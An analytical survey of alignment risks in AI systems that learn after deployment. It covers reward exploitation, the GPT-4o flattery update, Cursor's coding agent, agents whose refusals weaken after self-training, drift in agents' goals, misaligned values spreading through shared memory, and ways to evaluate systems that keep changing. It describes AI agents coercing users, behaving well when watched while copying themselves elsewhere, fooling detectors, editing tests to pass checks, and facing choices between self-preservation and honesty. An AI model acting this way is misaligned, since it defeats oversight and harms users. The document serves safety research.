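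Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton is mostly about danger, and it covers both interpretations of the reward. If the user's feedback is the real reward, the agent can get more reward by pressuring or changing the user. For the case where the current mixture is the reward, he asks the reader to imagine 100 signals with adjustable weights. The agent could force its user to exercise, attach the exercise tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase recorded sleep. He calls the set of possible weights a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting leads to behaviour like this, a better method of choosing among them doesn't help.

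The conclusion follows if every option is bad, but Byrnes doesn't prove that premise. He supports it with examples and a challenge to write a reward function that he can't find a way to exploit. Silver and Sutton's sketch isn't detailed enough to meet that challenge. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he stresses that programmers have to write reward functions in code, so they can't rely on an instruction being read sensibly. He accepts that the code could contain a second learning algorithm, but expects exploitation to continue in a different form.

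One critic argued that human feedback would deal with Byrnes's examples, because while the agent's values were forming, it would be too weak to force anyone to approve, and its attempts would earn penalties. Byrnes answered that a chess program that first learns that losing its queen is bad can later discover that sacrificing the queen sometimes wins. A good enough learner would likewise find out when coercion had begun to work. The critic also thought Byrnes relied too much on further learning to correct mistakes, since some questions, such as whether to value minds that run on computers, never produce a reward either way. Byrnes thought that human rewards could respond even to that question, because believing that a program is suffering can be unpleasant. But an agent with a behaviorist reward would have no such reaction, so the objection applies to the agents he is most worried about.

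Developers already train an agent, see what it does, revise the reward or the environment by hand, and try again, as Cursor did when its coding agent exploited invalid tool calls. Byrnes expects this loop to keep working until an agent is good enough at planning to treat the next revision as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well in front of its programmers while making copies of itself elsewhere.

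A commenter doubted that AI would ever get that far with the problem unsolved. They argued that systems that keep exploiting their rewards would produce impressive-looking papers and code that didn't work, so developers would have to solve specification gaming to make further progress. Byrnes disagreed, saying that someone could offer to press an AI's reward button if it earned a billion dollars, and press it only after the money had been in the bank for a while. An AI that cared only about the button would then do useful work until it could seize the button. He thought the method would fail for alignment research, because people can't reliably tell a correct solution from a persuasive one. The commenter thought that in many fields checking solutions is much easier than finding them, and the discussion ended there.

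### The revised series

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes defines technical alignment as building an AGI that actually has the motivations its designers intended, through suitable code, training environments and so on. This definition doesn't mention a fixed objective or an end to training. Byrnes also says that programmers control only the system's "childhood environment". The system eventually acts in the real world and keeps learning there, so its behaviour will depend on the reward function and the world. Byrnes therefore advises designers to mostly forget about its childhood.

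This is hard to reconcile with path-dependence, which implies that early experience can matter permanently. A commenter had compared training an AI to raising a child and thought that early teaching could make up for an imperfect reward. Byrnes replied that animals usually unlearn an association once it stops holding. A mouse that has learned that the smell of cheese comes before eating will lose the association if the cheese stops coming. He accepted that people sometimes learn something and get stuck with it, but regarded this as the exception. However, a system that can block its own updates could get stuck more often, and Byrnes expects capable systems to want to block them. His advice to forget about childhood is therefore safest for systems that can't yet block their updates.

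The neuroscience behind the lifetime analogy is also contested. Byrnes holds that the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns everything it knows within a lifetime. He says evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably disagree strongly. If the genome supplies specific concepts and ways of reasoning as well as drives, it encodes more than a reward function. The line between reward and learned desire would then be less clear in humans than in his model, though programmers could still build a machine with a clear line.

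Designers of such a machine would also have trouble checking its inner alignment, even if its reward code never changed. In the revised series, Byrnes asks whether they would have to keep pausing the system to examine its changing desires, and whether a less careful competitor would overtake them while they did. He gives high priority to research on designing reward functions, partly because the field has put far more effort into maximizing rewards than into deciding what they should be.

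## 2025 and 2026: experiments and cases of systems that change after release

Byrnes's learner is hypothetical, but many AI systems in use in late 2026 also learn after release. They mostly do this by collecting text, while their parameters (also called weights) stay the same. A language model can pick up a notation or a writing style from a few examples in a conversation, but it loses this when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the usual ways of saving it. ChatGPT and Claude condense past conversations into a profile of the user, which the model reads at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load a file of project notes in the same way. When a task gets too long for the model to read all at once, the software compresses hours of work into a summary.

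Some companies also retrain a model's weights on what its users do. Cursor's Tab and Composer models are the best-documented cases, and Daily Dose of Data Science dates the company's account of Composer to March 2026. Other firms now sell this kind of retraining as a service. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory, an 18-person start-up, connects to a customer's application, collects data on how well an openly available model performs there, and retrains the model automatically. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to teach models about contracts and company valuations. The founders say this is much safer than unsupervised self-improvement because people stay in control of the training.

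In all these products, the weights change between versions. Changing them while the model is answering is still a research topic, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model does it. Google's prototype Titans has a memory module that adjusts its own weights when it processes surprising text, but its largest version had only 760 million parameters. In November 2026, researchers reported that a model with 27 billion parameters had edited some of its own weights without any training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication.

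Researchers disagree about what limits weight updates. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) blames catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating is the loss of certification, because every safety review and benchmark report refers to the exact weights in the released file. In response to the safety worry, *Position* argues that a frozen system isn't a safe alternative, because it degrades as the world changes unless people intervene.

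To classify a failure in a system that changes after release as outer or inner misalignment, one has to know whether the objective changed or only the data did, and whether the fault came from the reward or from how the system learned. Reports often leave this information out. Researchers could often have settled the question by running one more comparison.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' ratings to the model's reward. It is the clearest product case in which the objective itself changed. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation), which reduced much of the harm.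 It then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

Adding a signal to the reward can reverse which answer it favours. In a hypothetical case, the older signals together score a balanced answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.2, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up half the reward, the balanced answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. If they make up 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.59. The scores from each signal are the same in both cases, and the model may have learned exactly what the mixture rewards.

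OpenAI said the changes together weakened the signal that limited flattery, which fits this picture. The company's wishes hadn't changed, since its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. On this account, the problem was a failure of outer alignment. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

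OpenAI could have tested its explanation by training all eight combinations of the three changes and measuring flattery in each, though its release process had no evaluation for flattery at the time. An easier check would have been to score some flattering and some balanced answers with the new reward mixture. If the flattering answers scored higher, the fault was in the reward, and if they scored lower, the model had learned something the reward didn't favour. OpenAI's account doesn't report either comparison.

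The company's first statement gave a slightly different diagnosis. OpenAI said, as quoted in the community forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating can honestly reflect how an answer felt to a user but be a poor guide to what the user will think a month later. Carroll and colleagues' models raise the same problem of which of a person's judgments should count, which would remain even if every rating were accurate.

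Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, relying on its other evaluations and on the approval of users who had tried it. Those users judged the model by much the same standard as the new reward signal, so their approval was poor evidence that the signal was sound.

### Composer's missing edits

In a second case, Cursor changed the reward for its coding agent after the model exploited the original one. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions, and Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. In a trial with users, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are close to what the training rewards, so they provide little evidence about side effects.

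One side effect was that the model began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and because of a quirk in the formula, asking never stopped being the safer choice. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model in use.

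Until Cursor intervened, only the data had changed. The habit scored well under the reward used at the time, so the fault lay in the reward, and changing it stabilised the behaviour. The evidence is better than in the GPT-4o case because Cursor traced the fault to one feature of the formula. But the evidence still comes from comparing an earlier period with a later one, and users or their tasks may have changed in between. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same version, one with the old reward and one with the new. Each copy would need its own randomly chosen users, because Cursor's method learns from the current version's own actions.

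### Helping a student hide the use of AI

In a third case, an agent learned successfully from its user, but someone else might object to what it learned. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights while people use it, and tested it on users simulated by a larger language model. One was a student who wanted help with maths homework but didn't want it to look as if AI had written it. The student asked for a revision whenever an answer contained signs of AI writing, such as bold text, numbered lists or a box around the final result.

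The agent was a small model with four billion parameters, and the judge was the same kind of model. The judge read each of the agent's answers with the user's next message and voted several times on whether the user seemed satisfied. The majority vote set the reward at 1, 0 or −1. If the user's message contained a correction, the judge also turned it into a short hint. The system then calculated which words the agent would have favoured if it had seen the hint, and trained it towards those words. The system updated the agent after every 16 examples.

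The student never stated the preference in the first message of a session. The experimenters counted the agent as having learned it once its first answer was acceptable in three consecutive sessions. With weight updates, this took an average of 19.2 sessions over five runs when only the student was training the agent. It took 11.6 when a teaching assistant was also training it to write detailed grading and a teacher was training it to write friendly comments. Mem0, which saves notes without changing the weights, took 13.4 and 13.6 sessions respectively, so it was faster than weight updates for the student alone but slower when several people shared the model.

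The rule for calculating rewards stayed the same throughout, and each user supplied different data. One could instead say that each user supplied a different objective, since an answer that pleased the student might not please the teaching assistant, who grades the homework and uses the same agent. Under either description, the agent did what was rewarded. If the school objects to homework that hides its origin, the fault is in the reward, which counts only the wishes of the person in the conversation.

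Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the agent learned the preference, which doesn't show what else it learned. An agent that learned "write without lists" would get the same rewards from this student as one that learned "help people conceal their use of AI." To distinguish the two, the experimenters could train a second agent for a student who just dislikes lists, then have both agents answer a teacher who asks whether AI wrote the homework. If only the first agent lied, training had taught it more than a writing style.

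### Agents that stop refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of experiments, reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested language-model agents before and after the agents changed their own weights, memory or workflow (the order in which they carry out the steps of a task). Most of these tests measure whether the agent still refuses harmful requests. A lower refusal rate means safety training has lost some of its effect, but it doesn't establish that the agent has a new goal.

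The experiment on weights used Absolute-Zero, in which one model writes coding tasks for itself and learns by solving them. This comes close to case (d), a system that sets its own goals, although its designers decided that the tasks should be coding problems it can learn from. After self-training, every model did worse on safety benchmarks. The experimenters repeated the training for 200 steps, testing the models every ten, and safety tended to fall as training went on. Safety could fall even if the self-written tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

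Some of these models began as base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose. An agent that operates a computer is a clearer example. Before it trained itself, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

The objective changed between the original training and the self-training. Developers had rewarded the computer agent's underlying model for many things, while the self-training rewarded only success at tasks. The self-training included no harmful requests, so its reward didn't favour harmful answers. By Shah's definition based on generalization, that makes this an inner failure. A developer could just as reasonably blame the reward for leaving out something the system needed to keep. Mixing a few harmful requests into the self-training,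 with rewards for refusing them, would help decide between these explanations. If that preserved the refusals, the omission caused the loss. A second control could give the model the same number of updates on tasks unrelated to coding, to find out whether any training has this effect.

Changes to an agent's memory or workflow can weaken its refusals even if the model's weights stay the same. In the memory experiment, an agent using a 480-billion-parameter model worked through a set of programming tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. In the workflow experiment, software tried 20 revisions of another agent's workflow and kept the one that did best at coding. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents for harmful code.

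| What changed | Result | Before | After | After, with a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The winning workflow, which generated three solutions and picked one, looked harmless. But the selection step favored detail, so it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated this with printed messages. The search had compared workflows by their coding scores, which didn't measure refusals. As with self-training, the experimenters could add harmful requests to the search and see whether it still chose this workflow.

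The memory result is harder to interpret because the comparison agent had no memory. The strategies may have encouraged the agent to finish every task. Any long passage about programming might also have made it treat the next request as ordinary programming. Giving the agent an equally long but irrelevant text would distinguish between these explanations.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents notice malicious code in software they find online. The best model refused to use the malicious code only 7.28% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when the prompt told it to check for safety. This is a serious weakness, but the test doesn't compare the agents before and after learning, so it isn't evidence that learning made them worse.

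### When the agent reads its past rewards

One of the memory experiments comes closer to showing that an agent has adopted a different aim. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of earlier actions and their feedback, then a new request. In one case, reassuring replies had done well in the record, and the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. In more than 60% of cases, top models chose actions that had done well in the past but now harmed the user or the business, which they never did with an empty memory.

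The team also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had begun to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

These experiments involved no training, so no training reward changed. The agents only read about past ratings. Leike had described a policy with fixed weights that has to infer its reward from what it observes, and these agents seem to have inferred the wrong one. The ratings were also a poor measure of what the business wanted, so both the feedback and the agents contributed to the failure.

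In some of the failures, the agents may have been copying their recorded actions rather than pursuing ratings. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, which suggests that deference to the record explains some of them. The experimenters could test this by keeping the recorded refunds but swapping the ratings, so that refunds had bad ones. An agent pursuing good ratings would then stop giving refunds, while one copying its past actions would continue.

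Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, ran a similar experiment in which the reward explicitly changed. They trained a small model to use a coding tool for maths. They trained one version with DPO, which learns from pairs of good and bad answers, and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The GRPO version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 0.5 for using the tool. In the later environment, using the tool reduced the reward by 0.7, and reasoning without it reduced the reward by 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The weights stayed fixed, but the agent read a history of its own choices and rewards. Han and colleagues gave it up to five easy problems and then tested it on hard ones.

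The agents used the tool less and less. Under the new rule, this was right for easy problems, because they could solve most of them without the tool and avoid losing 0.5 in reward. On hard problems, using the tool increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. The last column below combines the published figures with these rewards.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after | Change in reward per hard problem |
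|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% | −0.50 |

Every model lost more reward through wrong answers than it gained by using the tool less. The GRPO agent therefore did worse on hard problems under both the reward it was trained on and the one it met later, so this part of the failure is a fault in learning, whichever objective one chooses. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 157 problems, so a difference of a few points, such as the untrained model's fall in accuracy, could be due to chance. Also, "alignment" in this experiment means using a calculator-like tool, so misalignment here is very different from wanting to do harm.

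A history of easy problems that the agent had solved with the tool would have been a useful control. If tool use on hard problems fell just as much after that history, the length of the history would explain the drop better than the rewards in it.

Han and colleagues' second experiment supports a different conclusion. Eight agents had to decide whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, it shrank by 20%, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. When four colluders were needed, training against collusion had cut the initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. The agents then saw what everyone had done and earned. Over three rounds, collusion rose again where it was easy to succeed, but early failures discouraged it where six or eight colluders were needed. Colluding successfully three times multiplies an agent's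 capital by about 1.73, so judged by the reward they received after training, these agents had learned correctly. The fault lies in the environment, which rewards what the designers trained the agents not to do.

An agent can also depart from its goal when nobody has changed the goal or rewarded it for departing. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which agents were given a goal in their instructions and exposed to competing goals. In some tests, the agents first had to pursue another goal as a means to the one in their instructions. The experimenters compared the agents' later behaviour with a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when they were under pressure from their environment, though some kept to their goals much better than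 others.

The instruction remained the standard throughout, so the fault lies with the learner. Follow-up tests by Arike and colleagues suggest that agents become more prone to repeating patterns as the text they are reading gets longer. An agent that has been buying one kind of asset may keep buying it out of something like habit. Arike and colleagues define drift by behaviour, so such an agent has drifted even if it has not acquired a goal of its own.

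*SEABench* (2026) lets an agent save changes to its own skills or instructions while it works on some tasks, then tests it on different ones. Solving a maths problem might lead the agent to save a skill that later affects how it sends a calendar invitation. The paper calls a resulting loss of safety endogenous misalignment. In its example, an update helped with the first task, but the agent then applied it too widely. This is a failure of generalization, and it can happen without any change in the objective. Because the saved changes are separate from the weights, experimenters can remove one and repeat the later task to see whether the failure disappears.

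### Whether change alone causes drift

In most of these experiments, something such as a rating or a coding score pushes the system in a particular direction. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether an aligned system would become misaligned simply because developers keep modifying it. They hypothesize that it generally would, even if developers select for alignment at every step, as long as the tests they use are fixed and imperfect. Developers would correct or remove systems that fail the tests, leaving any misaligned systems that pass.

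They simulated 10,000 agents that all begin aligned but differ in how likely they are to drift and how easy they are to detect once they have. Selection removes agents that drift and get caught, so the remaining agents tend to drift slowly. The number of aligned agents therefore falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if an agent's chance of drifting at step n is 0.02/n, about 18% will have drifted after 10,000 steps and about 25% after a million. But if few agents drift slowly to begin with, many become misaligned and undetectable before the rate of drift settles.

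A second model has only four parameters and learns by gradient descent. One parameter makes a detector overestimate how aligned the model is. When the detector finds a problem, training can reduce the loss by making the model more aligned or by increasing the detector's overestimate, and it does some of both. Over time the detector becomes useless. Clymer and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty for fooling the detector, on the theory that fooling it might damage abilities the model needs.

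In this model the training objective never changes, so an outer failure would mean that the detector was a bad standard from the start. But the detector got worse because of what the model learned. As with rewards learned from people, classifying the failure as outer or inner depends on whether the detector counts as part of the objective or part of the system.

The team also fine-tuned two language models and tested them on emails in which honesty or obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. In one email, an AI developer asks its model to help argue against a law requiring off-switches for AI, and the model can either give accurate advice or protect itself by giving misleading advice. Llama-70B hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. Clymer and colleagues call the results mixed and inconclusive, and they guess that the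 hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or not to matter in practice.

One commenter thought that breaking a model's fine-tuning would normally return it towards its earlier behaviour as a base model, which might be incoherent but wouldn't amount to a new goal. They also argued that if developers train a system only to complete tasks and it misbehaves, they have trained it on a different objective, and "drift" is the wrong word. Shao and colleagues' self-training results could fit either description. Repeating the same fine-tuning with different random seeds would help to tell them apart, because random drift should move the copies in different directions, while pressure from the data should move them all in the same direction.

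Such experiments need to retest a model after each update. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that no amount of testing a model's outputs can certify how it will behave after another update.

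## 2025 and 2026: what is proposed in place of the split

If tests of one version of a model can't certify the next, researchers need to study the updates as well as the versions. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 take this approach. They cover how a system's goals could change while people are using it and what developers could do about it, and they rarely use the words "outer" and "inner".

The fullest account is *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and five colleagues. They describe three ways a language-model agent's goals might change after release. The agent could learn from data that its developer didn't choose, reorganize its values when it reflects on them, or pick up values from other copies through a shared memory.

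### The job as a further training phase

Before release, a developer can control what a model learns from, and can repair or remove a practice task that rewards cheating. Subramani and colleagues think agents that learn well on the job could get most of their training after release, from work nobody selected with alignment in mind. They suggest thinking of this later learning as another phase of training, whose objective is to do well at whatever job the agent has.

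They compare this with how jobs change people. Billing by the hour can make people less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. Suppose a law firm and a school start with identical copies of an agent. The law firm rewards its copy for hours billed, and the school rewards its copy for pupils' progress. After six months the copies could differ a good deal, even though the developer has not changed either. In the terms of 2019, each copy now has its own base objective, and its outer alignment depends on a reward its employer chose, perhaps without thinking of it as a reward.

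The inner question also arises again, because training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If the law firm's agent learned to pad its hours and then began lying about other things, the reward for billing wouldn't explain the other lies. Subramani and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment has many unexpected triggers, so a developer would have trouble predicting which jobs were risky.

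Attackers could use the same route. A company that offers fine-tuning can filter a customer's whole dataset before training on it, but someone could feed a continual learner the same material one piece at a time, which is much harder to detect.

Longer tasks may add to the problem. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, now gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for longer and to get feedback on the whole result every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer but will contain less information about how the agent got the result. Subramani and colleagues worry that tasks lasting weeks will put more pressure on agents to plan for outcomes.

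### Values that change on reflection

*Value systematization*, an earlier essay by Richard Ngo, describes how an agent might come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which explains many of those intuitions but conflicts with others. Ngo compares this to physicists learning to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. He thinks people trade off simplicity against keeping the values and goals they already have, which he calls conservatism. The balance varies by subject. For example, people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food.

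Suppose, for example, that training has led an AI agent to value emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy. It might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over people. Its behaviour need not change at first, because friendliness and a good reputation still bring influence, but it would change when the agent could gain more influence by betraying someone. Ngo says systematization isn't necessarily bad, but seems hard to predict or detect.

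Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one might learn acceptable values and later reason its way to different ones, without any reward for doing so. The 2019 definitions cover the result, since the agent's goal no longer matches its objective, but they don't describe the cause.

Subramani and colleagues expect reflection to trigger the change, and they give several reasons why an agent would reflect on its goals. The goals may conflict, as when being helpful would mean being less honest, so the agent has to rank them. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful thought.

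An agent may also change its mind about what exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An AI that values conscious beings and then decides that consciousness is an illusion might change its values in a way its developers would not want.

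A continual learner can save a conclusion like this, and every later session may start from it.

Subramani and colleagues report that several other researchers disagree with them about this. An agent might reflect only on how to achieve its goals and never ask whether they are worth achieving, or its training might give it values that survive reflection. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next post in the series, suggests an experiment. Researchers would give a model a list of principles that it may revise, pass the result to a fresh copy, and repeat until the copies stopped changing the list. This would show which principles a model tends to keep, though a stable list can still be bad. The writers don't plan to run the experiment themselves.

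Ngo thinks unfamiliar situations might trigger systematization, so a system could be mostly aligned at release and change later. He compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. He also expects systematization to lead AIs away from valuing reward for its own sake, because it is unclear what reward would mean after training stops. That argument is weaker for a continual learner, which keeps receiving rewards.

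### Spread between copies

Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how long-term memory can make an initially rare disposition more common or more potent. Suppose that in one session in 10,000, a coding agent writes the note "The checker ignores test files, so change those when stuck." An audit of 5,000 separate sessions has only about a 39% chance of finding such a note. But if a company runs 10,000 sessions a day that share a notes file, an agent will probably write the note on the first day, and every later session can read it.

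In some cases, the spread already runs through people or the internet. Subramani and colleagues describe chatbot personas that persuade users to post prompts online. Other people then use these prompts to call up the same persona. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a while often called itself MechaHitler on X.

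Mallen argues that values aimed at long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on to future copies. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objects that selection among text memories should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter thinks that if training hasn't produced power-seeking values, ordinary use is very unlikely to, but accepts that this argument is weaker if developers worked hard to prevent scheming during training and did nothing about it afterwards. The argument also seems weaker if a company rewards agents for results and lets the successful ones write the shared notes, because that selects more strongly.

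Unlike a deceptively aligned system, an agent in Mallen's scenario may not develop a wrong goal until after the audits, so it would have nothing to hide during them. Redwood Research therefore considers this the most plausible way for AIs to become consistently hostile in the near future. It still thinks this is quite unlikely for current AIs, which are poor at long-term planning and stealth. It wants companies' risk reports to assess whether an AI's motivations will stay stable throughout its use. Of the reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading in this way, and its overall risk assessment didn't mention it.

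### Bounded and readable updates

Subramani and colleagues think all these risks are much more severe if an agent's updates are unbounded and opaque. Updates are unbounded if the agent can move arbitrarily far from the version that its developer tested before release, and opaque if people can't read what it has learned. Both are matters of degree. A short file of notes is bounded and readable. Composer's retraining adjusts all the model's weights every few hours. Those changes are hard to read, and they are unbounded unless something limits how far the weights can move in total.

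The company can find and delete the line about test files if the coding agent's notes are readable. But if the agent learned the same trick through changes to its weights, the company may have to return to an earlier version and lose everything useful the agent has learned since.

Readable updates have their own weaknesses. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files can copy them and start new agents from them without stealing any weights. People may also read a note without foreseeing its effect. In Shao and colleagues' memory experiment, for example, the notes that weakened refusals were only programming strategies.

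Subramani and colleagues find it plausible that updates of this kind will be enough to automate most office jobs, but think that problems such as cancer research could require unbounded changes to the weights. They quote Steven Byrnes, who believes that an AI can't invent whole new fields by storing text alone. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, opaque updates, though competition from openly available agents could change that. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* expresses the hope that early choices will last, because switching away from text will be harder once developers have built tools around readable memories.

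A bound keeps an agent near a version whose behaviour people have tested, so it is only as good as those tests. It doesn't establish that the agent's goal is right, and it can stop a bad goal from improving.

### Evaluating a system that keeps changing

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then keeps updating its weights based on what users accept, reject and correct. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that users who object usually have a good reason, and it refuses less often even though nobody has attacked it, so the original test results no longer describe how it behaves.

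Barez suggests limits on how far a model may drift before developers must retest it, logs of what it has learned, and a separation between the parts that hold its safety behaviour and the parts that learn. But a model that learns from constant testing may simply learn to pass the tests. Barez hopes researchers will eventually be able to check the mechanisms behind a behaviour. If they knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, for example, they could inspect those features after every batch of updates. Researchers have no mature methods for tracking such features as a model learns.

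In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk she gave in 2025 and 2026, Stephanie Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model and updating it every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, far too many to test the way models are now tested before release. Chan also says that reinforcement learning for alignment is too expensive to do repeatedly. Cursor retrains Composer with reinforcement learning several times a day, which is some evidence against this, but it does so for one shared model and mostly rewards useful edits.

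Chan mentions a kind of test that takes less effort, which checks whether a model treats related cases consistently. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if those laws change between 2025 and 2030. The shop with the refund agent could check that the agent gives the same answer to identical requests from customers with different names, and it wouldn't have to rewrite the test when its refund policy changed. However, an agent that wrongly gave everyone a refund would pass. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such tests to continual learning, and that they probably aren't enough by themselves.

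Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), propose evaluating the path a system takes as it learns. They describe the system by an internal state z, which can include its conversation so far, its memories and its weights. Given an input x, it produces an output with probabilities p(· | z, x). In slightly simplified notation, the state then changes by an update rule U:

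z_(t+1) = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t),

where y_t is the output and r_t is the feedback. For a frozen system without memory, z never changes. Barez reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights, but Pacchiardi and colleagues also count learning within a conversation and learning through stored notes.

They propose putting a system through long periods of simulated use, with simulated users who react to what it does. At intervals, the evaluators would switch off its learning and measure its behavioural profile, which is what it can do and what it tends to do. They would use the results to train monitors that predict how a system's profile will change, given its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

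Such predictions may fail if small differences grow. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by 0.001 on a measure of honesty that runs from 0 to 1, and then have the same experiences. If each update multiplies the difference by 1.1, it reaches about 0.12 after 50 updates and 0.96 after 72. If each update multiplies it by 0.9, it practically disappears. A system may also have several states it tends to settle into, and the simulations might never reach the bad ones. A single bad trajectory shows that a system can go wrong, but good trajectories don't rule that out, however many there are.

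Pacchiardi and colleagues think that experiments should determine how common these problems are, and that this work can begin with today's systems. They also suggest designs that would make prediction easier, such as update rules that shrink differences, limits on how much a system may learn before predictions become unreliable, and circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning. However, an update rule that shrinks every difference makes the effects of an early correction fade along with those of an early mistake, so developers would have to keep repeating the correction.

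A behavioural profile doesn't show that an agent is inner aligned, because a deceptive agent could have the same profile as an honest one. People also have to decide which profiles are undesirable, and that is an outer alignment question.

### Repeating the alignment training

Developers could also try to correct a system's values as often as it learns. Subramani and colleagues suggest that companies require regular character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and ways of behaving. An agent might get a small amount each day before the company releases the updated version. Subramani and colleagues cite Cursor's method as a similar arrangement, but Jackson and colleagues' account of that method doesn't describe any character training.

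Whether a small amount of character training would be enough depends on how strongly the agent's work weakens the trained behavior. Suppose an agent refuses improper requests with probability h. Each day's work multiplies h by 0.98, and each night's character training closes a tenth of the gap between h and 1. Measured after the night's training, h settles at about 85%. If the training closes only a hundredth of the gap, h settles at about 34%.

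*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, gives a general formula for this kind of training. The model's parameters θ should minimize

L_pref^(t)(θ) + λR(π_θ, π_<t) − γM_<t.

L_pref^(t) is the loss measured against people's preferences at time t. R is a retention term that keeps the model's policy π_θ close to earlier policies that people had judged aligned, and M is an optional term for memories of past preferences. λ and γ set the weights of these two terms.

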